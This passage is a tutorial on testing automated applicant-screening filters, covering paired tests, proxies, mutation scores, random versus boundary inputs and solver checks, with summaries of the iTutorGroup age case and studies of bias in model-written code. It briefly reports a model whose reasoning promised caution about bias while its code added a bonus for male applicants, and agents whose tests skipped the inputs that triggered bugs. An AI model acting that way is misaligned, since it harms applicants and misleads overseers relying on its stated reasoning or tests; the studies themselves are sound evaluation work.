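The code is the other place to look. Python's `ast` module can list every constant in a program:

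```python
import ast
constants = {node.value for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source))
             if isinstance(node, ast.Constant)}
```

Here `source` contains the filter's three lines as text. The result has nine constants: 365, 18, 2, 5, 12, "Yes" and the three degree names. All but 12 have an obvious connection to the specification, so the tester can try 11, 12 and 13 in every numeric field that shouldn't matter. Constants are especially useful for finding narrow conditions, such as a single postcode, which random values would seldom hit. If a program loads its lists from a separate file, the tester needs those values as well.

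Screening code may treat synthetic records differently from real ones, so it helps to read the code and to test it on altered copies of real records.

### The iTutorGroup case

A job applicant ran this kind of test on an employer. In May 2022, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, sued iTutorGroup, three companies that hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC (2022), the companies programmed their application software in 2020 to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and turned away more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age.

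According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, the case began with a woman over 55 who applied with her real date of birth and was rejected by the software. She applied again with a later date of birth and received an interview. Boudjalis, who co-wrote a legal commentary on the case, describes the two applications as otherwise identical. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2023), a law firm's review of EEOC lawsuits, presents this account as part of the EEOC's allegations.

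The EEOC (2023) announced in September that the companies had agreed to pay the rejected applicants $365,000. The companies had contested the claims in court filings and, according to Boudjalis, admitted no wrongdoing. No court ruled on what the software did. The two sides had planned to examine the rejected applications in a second phase of fact-finding but settled before it began.

One pair of applications is suggestive but not conclusive, because something besides the date of birth could have changed between them. For example, the company might have had more vacancies the second time. A tester with access to the software can run both records within seconds of each other and repeat the comparison with other applicants' records.

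The alleged rule also shows why changing one field can be too little:

| Age | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | not rejected | not rejected |
| 57 | rejected | not rejected |
| 65 | rejected | rejected |

A test that changes just the applicant's sex exposes the difference only when the applicant is between 55 and 59. To find such rules, the tester can let Hypothesis vary all the irrelevant fields at once and then shrink any failure to the fields that caused it.

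The published accounts leave it unclear whether the age limit for women included 55-year-olds. The EEOC gives the limit as "55 or older", while the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes "over age 55".

### Fields that stand in for others

The settlement barred the companies from asking for a date of birth before making a job offer. But a form without one might still ask for a graduation year, and someone who finished a first degree in 1982 is probably in their sixties. A field that carries information about another in this way is called a *proxy*.

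Proxies make the results of paired tests harder to interpret. Suppose the eligible applicant was born in 1990 and graduated in 2012. If the tester changes only the graduation year to 1982, the record describes someone who graduated before they were born. The filter might reject it because of a reasonable check for impossible dates, or because it uses graduation year as a proxy for age. Three runs help to separate these explanations.

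| Change | Year of birth | Graduation year | If the outcome changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date only | 1960 | 2012 | the code probably uses age |
| Graduation year only | 1990 | 1982 | the code uses the graduation year, perhaps only to catch impossible records |
| Both | 1960 | 1982 | the code uses age, graduation year or both |

If the outcome changes only in the second run, the cause is probably a check for impossible dates. If it changes in the second and third runs but not the first, the code probably has a condition on the graduation year itself.

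The grant specification requires applicants to live in the district, and a program could reasonably infer residence from the postcode, so moving an applicant to a postcode outside the district should change the outcome. The tester should therefore switch only between postcodes within the district. If that changes the outcome, the filter uses a criterion the specification does not list.

Such a test doesn't show whom the criterion affects. A filter that never reads an applicant's ethnicity will pass every test that changes the ethnicity field, even if it excludes postcodes where most residents belong to one ethnic group. To detect this, the tester has to compare outcomes between groups of real applicants or look up who lives in the excluded areas. People who took long parental leave or were seriously ill probably have more gaps of over a year, so D6 could also disadvantage mothers without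 using their sex.

### Paired tests on code written by models

Researchers have used paired tests to measure how often language models add conditions on personal characteristics to the code they write. *Bias Unveiled* (Ling, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) applied an early example, a test system from November 2024 called Solar, to 343 programming tasks. The tasks included deciding who should receive a social benefit, a university award or a licence. Each task gave a model the outline of a Python program describing a person, and the model had to write a function that returned True or False.

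Solar then created people who were identical except for one characteristic, such as gender, religion or marital status, and checked whether the function gave them all the same result. In one example, a function for finding suitable journalists excluded transgender people.

Ling and colleagues had four models each write five programs per task. They counted a program as biased if at least one of seven characteristics changed the result when it shouldn't have. By this measure, 61% of programs by GPT-3.5 Turbo were biased, compared with 40% by Google's codechat-bison, 36% by Claude 3 Haiku and 28% by Code Llama 70B.

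The totals depend partly on which characteristics the researchers considered irrelevant to each task. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most common of these were education (35%) and employment status (33%), ahead of gender (21%) and race (19%). A programmer might think that education matters for a job, but in screening the specification determines which criteria apply. Any condition it doesn't contain is a departure, even if it seems sensible.

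Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, tested generated code on altered copies of existing records instead of invented people. They had GPT-4o and Gemini write functions to assess credit risk, predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and predict whether a defendant would reoffend. They collected 100 functions for each setting and ran them on records from a public dataset and on copies with one characteristic changed to each of its other possible values.

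When GPT-4o could choose which fields to use, 78% of its income functions were biased on sex, 99% on age and 93% on marital status, but none on race. Gemini's results were similar. The models were asked for predictions, and age helps predict income, so a high figure for age doesn't mean that the model ignored an instruction.

Chen and colleagues called a function biased only if the change affected at least about 10% of the people in the dataset. They chose this cut-off because there is no theoretical basis for a particular value. The cut-off would be too lenient for screening. D6 can affect only applicants whom the first two lines would admit. If those were 8% of all applicants, D6 could affect every one of them and still fall below the cut-off.

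Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined nine openly available models on hiring, college admission and medical treatment in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*. Their checker read each program for conditions that gave different scores to different groups, rather than running it on paired records. This method can find a one-point bonus for men that never changes a final decision in the test data, but it can miss conditions written in an unexpected form. When a filter calculates a score, a tester can get some of the same benefit by comparing the scores of paired records as well as their outcomes.

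On average, 64% of programs were biased when the models wrote code directly and 40% when they reasoned in words first. Some of this apparent improvement could come from code too poor to contain a recognisable scoring rule. In the four models whose bias fell most, code quality also fell by 24% to 70%, as measured by a tool that checks Python code for errors and poor style. In the other five, bias fell only from 61% to 56% on average.

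The reasoning also did not reliably predict what the code would do. In one case, a model assessing applicants to a teacher-training programme wrote that it should be "cautious about bias", then wrote code that added a point for applicants who were male or belonged to certain racial groups.

### How much the prompt contributes

These rates partly reflect how the researchers requested the code. Solar's prompts list all seven sensitive characteristics with their possible values, then instruct the model to decide which fields are necessary. The tasks that Sun and colleagues used also supply sensitive characteristics as inputs. Their presence may lead a model to use them.

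Chen and colleagues measured this effect by changing the instructions for the credit functions. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's functions that were biased on sex.

| Instruction | Biased on sex |
|---|---|
| Use all the listed fields | 62% |
| Choose the fields you consider essential | 21% |
| First name the fields the task needs, then choose from the list | 1% |
| The same, after an explanation that sex is a protected characteristic | 0% |

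Most of the original 62% therefore came from the instruction to use every field, but a fifth of the functions still used sex when the model was allowed to leave it out. Asking the model to think of its own fields first was not a reliable remedy either, because it raised the share of functions biased on race from 7% to 80% among those that predicted reoffending. Naming the protected characteristic reduced the share of biased functions to 0% in every combination of dataset and characteristic tested.

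The order of the fields had a smaller effect. When Sun and colleagues moved the sensitive characteristics from the start of the list to the end, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 50% to 44%, while the rate for Qwen3 8B changed little.

Supplying sensitive fields is somewhat realistic, because real tables of applicants often contain age, sex and address. Requiring the models to invent the criteria is less realistic. None of these studies gave them a complete list like the grant's and told them to consider nothing else. The results show that models can add such conditions, but not how often a current agent would add one to written criteria. Most of the models are also several generations old.

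### Instructions, feedback and review

A general request for fairness can increase bias. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) extended the work on Solar with the same four models. Asking the models to think step by step and "ensure fairness" raised the share of biased programs from 61% to 73% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 40% to 56% for codechat-bison. It made no clear difference for the other two. These results contrast with the effect of naming a protected characteristic in Chen and colleagues' experiment, probably because that instruction identified the field to avoid, though the models and tasks also differed.

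Test results were more useful as feedback. When Ling and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo which characteristics had changed the outcome and asked it to revise the code, the share of biased programs fell from 61% to 29%, then to 15% and 9% in two further rounds. The same tests guided the revisions and measured the improvement, so the final figure provides little evidence about conditions those tests can't detect. Rabbi and colleagues acknowledge that changing one characteristic at a time misses both proxies and rules that depend on several characteristics together.

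Examples can help too. Chen and colleagues showed GPT-4o three unbiased functions, each with an explanation of which fields to use or avoid. This reduced the share of income functions biased on age from 99% to 6%. In the other settings, the share was at most 7%. The examples came from the same tasks and dealt with the same characteristic, so this method works only for fields that someone has already thought of.

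Sun and colleagues instead built a system that detects biased reasoning and rewrites it before the model produces code. It reduced the average rate from 56% to 9% on the tasks they developed it for. On 32 tasks from Solar, which included unfamiliar characteristics such as religion and marital status, the rate fell only from 60% to 54%.

Rabbi and colleagues tried a method that resembles rule 7 of the grant specification. Before GPT-3.5 Turbo writes any code, a separate agent reads the task description and divides the fields into those the task requires and those the code must not use. Any field the description doesn't call for goes into the second group. Other agents then check the finished code against these groups and repair it. Over three rounds of repair, the share of biased programs fell from 48% to 17%.

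Almost all of the remaining bias concerned employment status, which still affected 17% of programs, while no other characteristic affected more than 4%. Rabbi and colleagues think the reviewing agent accepted these conditions because employment is related to income and so seemed relevant, which is probably also why the first agent had included them. A paired test can detect such a condition without anyone judging its relevance. If two people who differ only in employment status get different outcomes, the tester can report the condition to whoever is responsible for the criteria.

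## How much departing behaviour the tests expose

Changing the irrelevant fields exposed D6, so the tester has now found all six departures in the grant filter. The total grew with each new kind of record:

| Records in the test | Departures they add | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary applicants | none | 0 of 6 |
| Values at numeric and date thresholds | D1, D2 | 2 of 6 |
| Blanks | D3 | 3 of 6 |
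| Wordings at category edges | D4 | 4 of 6 |
| Combinations of conditions | D5 | 5 of 6 |
| Changes to fields that shouldn't matter | D6 | 6 of 6 |

This perfect score does not indicate how well the methods would work on real filters, because the example was designed to contain a departure for each method. The count also gives every departure equal weight, although some affect many more people than others.

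### Departures found and people affected

Suppose 1,000 people applied last year and the filter wrongly decided 100 of their applications, each because of a single departure from the stated criteria. The last column shows how likely a tester is to come across each departure by checking 50 of the 1,000 applications at random.

| Departure | Applicants decided wrongly | Chance of at least one among 50 |
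|---|---|---|
| D1 (age calculation) | 1 | 5% |
| D2 (exactly 2 years) | 12 | 45% |
| D3 (blanks) | 30 | 78% |
| D4 (degree wordings) | 45 | 90% |
| D5 (missing brackets) | 8 | 33% |
| D6 (gaps) | 4 | 18% |

A tester who finds D1, D2, D5 and D6 has found four of the six departures, but repairing those four corrects only 25 of the 100 wrong decisions, whereas repairing D3 and D4 corrects 75.

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1997), in *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability*, analyse this difference. They compare *debug testing*, where testers choose inputs that they expect to fail, with *operational testing*, where they draw inputs at random as they occur in real use. If fault *i* affects a share *qᵢ* of real cases, and the tester repairs every fault that appears in *T* random cases, the expected share of wrong decisions that remains is

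∑ *qᵢ*(1 − *qᵢ*)ᵀ.

With 50 random applications, the tester finds on average only 2.7 of the 6 departures, but repairing them cuts wrong decisions from 100 to about 27 per 1,000. The tester who found four departures left 75 wrong decisions per 1,000. The formula assumes that each repair removes a departure completely and adds no new one.

For debug testing, the chance that a chosen test exposes the fault replaces the second *qᵢ*. A synthetic record with the right birth date exposes D1 every time, while 50 random applications have a 5% chance of exposing it. Frankl and colleagues point out that when failures are extremely rare, only deliberately chosen tests have a significant chance of causing one. A rare departure can still be serious, for instance if it excludes people because of their age.

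### Planting faults to measure a test set

The tester can't calculate what share of a real filter's departures the tests find, because nobody knows how many there are. The total is known for mutants, which are copies of a filter with one deliberate fault each. The tester starts with a filter that passes all the tests, makes the mutants and runs the tests on each. A test set *kills* a mutant if the mutant gives at least one record the wrong outcome. The share of mutants killed is the *mutation score*.

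Here is a repaired version of the grant filter:

```python
refer = df[["dob", "district", "years", "degree"]].isna().any(axis=1)
ok = ((df.dob <= cutoff) & (df.district == "Yes") & (df.years >= 2)
      & (df.degree.isin(accepted) | (df.years >= 5)) & ~refer)
```

`cutoff` is 1 September 2008, and `accepted` lists every wording that the officer counts as a bachelor's degree or higher. The table compares two test sets on 12 mutants of this filter. The first contains the 24 combinations from the decision table. The second contains the 49 records that the tester sent through both programs, without the unrealistic "yes" in the district field.

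| Planted fault | 24 combinations | 48 records |
|---|---|---|
| `years > 2` instead of `years >= 2` | survives | killed |
| `years > 5` instead of `years >= 5` | survives | survives |
| `dob < cutoff` instead of `dob <= cutoff` | survives | killed |
| No age condition | killed | killed |
| No district condition | killed | killed |
| No brackets around the "or" | killed | killed |
| "And" instead of "or" | killed | killed |
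| "Doctorate" missing from the accepted degrees | survives | survives |
| No referral for blanks | survives | killed |
| No referral for a blank degree | survives | killed |
| Rejects gaps of more than 12 months | survives | survives |
| Rejects applicants over 70 | survives | survives |
| **Mutation score** | **4 of 12** | **8 of 12** |

The four mutants survived because the larger set has no applicant with exactly 5 years' experience and no degree, none with a doctorate, none with a long gap and none over 70. Adding one otherwise qualified applicant of each kind raises the score to 12 out of 12. That figure is partly circular, because the tester chose the new records to kill these mutants. To measure the improved set fairly, a colleague should plant new faults without looking at the records.

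Tools can make many mutants automatically. *Teralizer* (Glock, Bauer and Pinzger, 2025) lists typical changes, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, "and" with "or", or one constant with another. For Python, the two most actively maintained tools are cosmic-ray and mutmut, according to *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026). But such changes only alter conditions already in the code, so the tester has to add the last two faults in the table by hand.

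Some mutants behave exactly like the original. If the programme stores experience to one decimal place, `years > 1.9` gives the same result as `years >= 2` for every possible applicant. No test can kill such an *equivalent mutant*, so it shouldn't count towards the score. *Etna* (Keles, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a platform for comparing property-based tests, avoided this problem by using faults collected by hand and making sure that each one violated the specification. It also repeated each test, usually ten times, and counted a fault as found only if every run exposed it within the time limit. A Hypothesis test of the grant filter should be repeated in the same way, because a single run may expose a fault by chance.

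A mutant can also be irrelevant to a particular test. A test of the rule "everyone admitted is at least 18" will never detect a fault in the experience condition. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) therefore counts only mutants that can violate the property under test.

*Code coverage*, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, is a more familiar measure. Keles and colleagues rejected it because higher coverage doesn't always mean that tests find more bugs. It is especially uninformative for the grant filter, where testing a single applicant runs every line.

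A mutation score of 67% doesn't mean the tests will find 67% of real departures. Glock and colleagues cite evidence that the score correlates with the detection of real faults, but *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* cites research that found only a weak correlation when test sets were the same size. Both can be true if larger test sets tend to score higher and also detect more real faults. The score is therefore more useful for finding gaps in the tests, or for comparing two test sets on the same filter, than for grading a single test set.

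### How many planted bugs agents find

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents could find 365 bugs that the researchers had planted across 100 problems. The problems were based on 40 real Python libraries for tasks such as handling dates, file formats and data structures. The researchers designed the bugs so that random inputs from Hypothesis' default strategies would almost never trigger them. Each agent received a faulty library, its documentation and a set of existing, passing tests. A bug counted as found if at least one of the agent's own tests failed on the faulty library and passed after the researchers removed only that bug.

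Eight models attempted each problem three times with each of two prompts. The open-ended prompt asked for a test that would fail because of a bug. The property-based prompt told the models to write at least five property-based tests in Hypothesis from the documentation, without first looking for a particular bug. The models found between 42.1% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 83.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the bugs with the property-based prompt, and between 31.4% and 76.7% with the open-ended prompt. Six models did better with the property-based prompt, by up to 24.5 percentage points, but Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2 did worse.

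The researchers sorted the bugs into three classes by what a test had to do to trigger them. The table shows the average share found across the eight models.

| What triggers the bug | Bugs | Open-ended prompt | Property-based prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One condition, such as a value in a certain range | 87 | 59% | 73% | 66% |
| Several conditions at once | 184 | 55% | 66% | 60% |
| Several operations, or a comparison between runs | 94 | 48% | 55% | 51% |

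In the grant filter, D2 resembles the first class and D5 the second.

Finding one bug was much easier than finding them all. With the property-based prompt, Sonnet 4.6 found at least one bug in 92.7% of problems but every bug in only 67.0%. With the open-ended prompt, it found at least one in 98.0% but every bug in only 43.0%, probably because that prompt asked for a single failing test. A tester who stops at the first failure in a screening filter could also miss others, since D5 can hide D1 and D2.

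Jing and colleagues examined 160 failures with each prompt. With the open-ended prompt, 59% of the failures came from a wrong expected result, and 32% from using a few fixed inputs that missed the bug. With the property-based prompt, wrong expected results fell to 21%, and most of the failures involved the choice of inputs. In 31%, the agent used `assume()` to skip the inputs that would have triggered the bug. For example, Sonnet 4.6 excluded equal values from a test when the bug affected only duplicates. In another 31%, the strategy covered the wrong range, like the grant strategy that set every gap to 0.

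Combining tests from different prompts and models exposed more bugs. Sonnet 4.6's property-based tests found 86.8% of the bugs in at least two of three runs. Adding its tests from the open-ended prompt raised this to 95.1%, and combining the tests from all models and prompts raised it to 99.5%, or all but two bugs.

These rates may be too low for ordinary bugs, because the researchers removed or redesigned problems on which two reference models had found every bug. The models are also from February 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But the rates could be too high for unlisted criteria. The planted bugs included threshold errors (18%), wrong operators (12%) and missing operations (8%), but the researchers had no separate class for added conditions like D6.

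### Random records and chosen records

Random inputs often find faults quickly. Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, used mutants to evaluate the tests of 40 projects. On average, each property-based test found about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test, which checks specific inputs against fixed results. When the researchers varied the number of random inputs, 76% of the detected mutants were found within the first 20 inputs.

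The 50-fold figure compares individual tests, not whole test sets or equal amounts of work, and one property-based test usually tries many inputs. Property-based tests that looked for errors, checked data types or checked whether a collection contained an item were over 19 times as effective as other kinds. Looking for errors or checking data types would be little use for the grant filter, because it runs without an error and returns True or False for each applicant despite its six departures from the criteria.

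Similarly, the 76% leaves out mutants that the tests never found. With the grant strategy in Hypothesis, 20 random records would almost certainly expose D5. After the tester repaired D5, another 20 would have only about a 2% chance of exposing D2.

Property-based tests may also add little to a thorough set of chosen examples. Glock and colleagues automatically converted developers' tests for widely used Java code into property-based ones. The original tests killed 80.35% of mutants, and the conversion added only 0.05 to 0.07 percentage points. Because their tool took its properties from the code itself, the experiment doesn't show what a tester could gain by writing new properties from a specification.

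*An Empirical Analysis of Equivalence Partitioning, Boundary Value Analysis and Random Testing* (Reid, 1997) compares three ways of choosing test inputs, using about 20,000 lines of code from an aircraft's electronic systems. The faults came from real fault reports (Reid, *Software Component Testing*, 1997). Reid considered every set of inputs that would satisfy each method, rather than trying one set per method, and every input that would cause a failure.

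With equivalence partitioning, the tester can use any of the 381 values from 2.0 to 40.0 years for the upper group. Only 2.0 exposes D2, so a random choice exposes it 0.3% of the time. Boundary-value analysis requires the tester to use 2.0, so it always exposes D2.

Reid found that boundary-value analysis was more than twice as effective as either equivalence partitioning or random testing. Random testing needed 8 tests per module to match equivalence partitioning and about 50,000 to match boundary-value analysis.

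Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They start with a program that fails on a share θ of inputs. The probability that *n* random tests reveal at least one failure is

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ.

If the tester divides the inputs into *K* groups and takes *nᵢ* from group *i*, where the failure rate is θᵢ, the probability is

1 − ∏(1 − θᵢ)^*nᵢ*, with the product running over all *K* groups.

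Hamlet and Taylor compared these probabilities under many assumptions about where failures occur. In one case with 25 groups and one test in each, testing by group found a failure 75% of the time, compared with 66% for 25 random tests. A modest number of extra random tests could make up such differences. Dividing the inputs clearly helped only when it put more tests where failures were likely.

This fits Reid's results quite well. In both studies, broad groups were little better than random inputs, whereas boundary values concentrate the tests where programmers often make mistakes. Hamlet and Taylor also suggest "suspicion testing", or testing the most doubtful parts of a program more heavily, such as those changed late or with a history of failure. For a screening filter, these could be the conditions that an agent had to rewrite.

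Hamlet and Taylor's main objection concerns tests that all pass. If a tester tries one input from each of 100 groups and finds no failure, the tester can be highly confident only that the program fails less than about 1 time in 25. To be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a million uses, the tester needs about 4.6 million random inputs from real use, all with correct results. Reid's evidence is therefore the better guide for finding departures, and Hamlet and Taylor's argument applies when a tester wants to know how many people might still get a wrong decision from a filter.

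None of these studies measured how many departures tests find in screening filters written by agents. Their percentages come from libraries, aircraft software and mathematical models, so a tester can use them to choose methods but not to predict the detection rate for a particular filter.

### When no test fails

Hamlet and Taylor's formula also gives the chance that a fault goes unnoticed, (1 − θ)ⁿ. If a hidden condition affects 1 applicant in 1,000, then 200 random tests miss it with probability

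0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82%.

For a 95% chance of finding it, the tester needs almost 3,000.

| Share of records affected | Missed by 100 tests | Missed by 200 tests | Tests for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 13% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 82% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 98% | 29,956 |

The column for 100 tests is close to common practice. According to *Using Relative Lines of Code to Guide Automated Test Generation for Python* (2021), widely used automated testing tools, other than those that search for security flaws, run for about 60 seconds or 100 tests by default.

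A tester can also turn the formula around to find out what a run without failures rules out. The largest failure rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing no failures satisfies (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small values of θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so

θ ≈ 3/*n*.

The *rule of three* gives an approximate upper limit for the failure rate when a test finds no failures. If a tester checks 200 random applications by hand and finds no wrong decisions, the 95% upper limit is about 3/200, or 1.5%, so the filter could still wrongly decide about 15 of every 1,000 applications.

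The rule requires a random sample of the people to whom the conclusion will apply, so it doesn't work for hand-picked records. Suppose the tester repairs D1 to D5 but misses D6. All 48 records in the earlier test set now pass, and the rule gives an upper limit of about 6% (3/48) on the failure rate. But if the programme attracts parents returning to work, 40% of its qualified applicants might have gaps of more than a year, and the filter would reject all of them. The tests would miss this because none of the 48 records has a long gap.

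A high failure rate among hand-picked records is equally hard to interpret. The filter and the colleague's program disagreed on 22 of 49 records (45%) because the tester had chosen difficult cases. Frankl and colleagues explain that the failure rate in such tests need not be related to the rate in real use.

Records from Hypothesis aren't a random sample of applicants either. The grant strategy draws birth dates evenly from 1940 to 2012 and places half the applicants outside the district. So 3,000 passing records would not show that the filter is wrong for fewer than 1 in 1,000 real applicants.

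### Reading the code, replaying real records and using a solver

Three other checks can find departures that synthetic records miss, or show how many people they affect.

| Check | Can find departures that affect nobody in last year's data | Counts affected applicants | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records | yes, if the tester thinks of the case | no | missing cases |
| Reading the code | yes | no | conditions that look right |
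| Replaying real applications | no | yes | mistakes shared with the reference |
| Solver | yes | no | errors in translating the code |

Reading the code is the quickest way to notice D6, however few applicants have long gaps, because the third line uses a field that the specification doesn't mention. D5 is easier to overlook because the second line lists the right conditions in the right order and lacks only a pair of brackets.

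In a *replay*, the tester runs the filter and the reference implementation on all of last year's real applications and examines the disagreements. This is the most direct way to count the people affected. In the invented pool of 1,000, a correct reference would disagree with the filter on all 100 wrong decisions, which the tester could then group by cause. Both programs may share a mistake, so the tester can also check a random sample of the agreements by hand. If all 150 agreements in a sample are correct, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2% on the error rate among the rest.

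Because a replay uses real people's data, the tester also needs permission to run it.

A *solver* is a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The tester translates both the specification and the filter into such conditions and asks for an applicant on whom they differ. Here is the original grant filter in Z3, a widely used solver:

```python
from z3 import And, Bool, Int, Not, Or, Solver

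days, tenths, gap = Int("days"), Int("tenths"), Int("gap")
district, degree = Bool("district"), Bool("degree")

spec = And(days >= 6574, district, tenths >= 20,
           Or(degree, tenths >= 50))
code = And(Or(And(days / 365 >= 18, district, tenths > 20, degree),
              tenths >= 50),
           Not(gap > 12))

s = Solver()
s.add(days >= 0, tenths >= 0, gap >= 0, spec != code)
print(s.check())
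```

`days` is the applicant's age in days, and `tenths` is their experience in tenths of a year. The program prints `sat`, which means at least one applicant gets different outcomes, and `s.model()` gives an example. The tester repairs the cause and runs the solver again. Once D1, D2 and D5 are gone, any applicant it finds must have a gap of more than 12 months, even though the tester never suggested testing gaps. Once the tester repairs D6, the program prints `unsat`. This proves that the two sets of conditions agree for every possible combination of values, which testing a sample of records cannot do.

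The same method can compare database queries. Suppose one query selects applicants with `years >= 2` and another also requires `NOT (gap_months > 12)`. If every `gap_months` value in a table is present and no greater than 12, both queries return the same people, so comparing their results doesn't show the difference. A solver can construct a row that only the first query returns. The checker in Dutta and Moharir's experiment could flag a valid query because it was phrased differently from the reference. A solver could in principle distinguish such queries from ones that gave the right answer only because of the data in that database.

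The proof applies only to the translated conditions. The Z3 program above can't find D3, because it doesn't represent blank values, or D4, because it reduces every degree wording to True or False. It also counts experience in whole tenths, so it would miss an applicant whose three jobs add up to 1.9999999999999998 years. To cover such cases, the tester has to reproduce exactly how pandas handles missing values, text and decimals.

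Automatic translation is difficult for the same reason. To create property-based tests, Teralizer turns the path that a test takes through the code into logical conditions. Glock and colleagues tried it on 632 real Java projects, and only 1.7% completed the whole process. Many of the others failed because the analysis didn't support the types of data they used. Whole numbers in simple comparisons cause few problems, but text, lists and complex objects are much harder to represent. For a long screening program, the tester may therefore have to limit the solver to the numeric conditions and test blanks and wordings with records instead.
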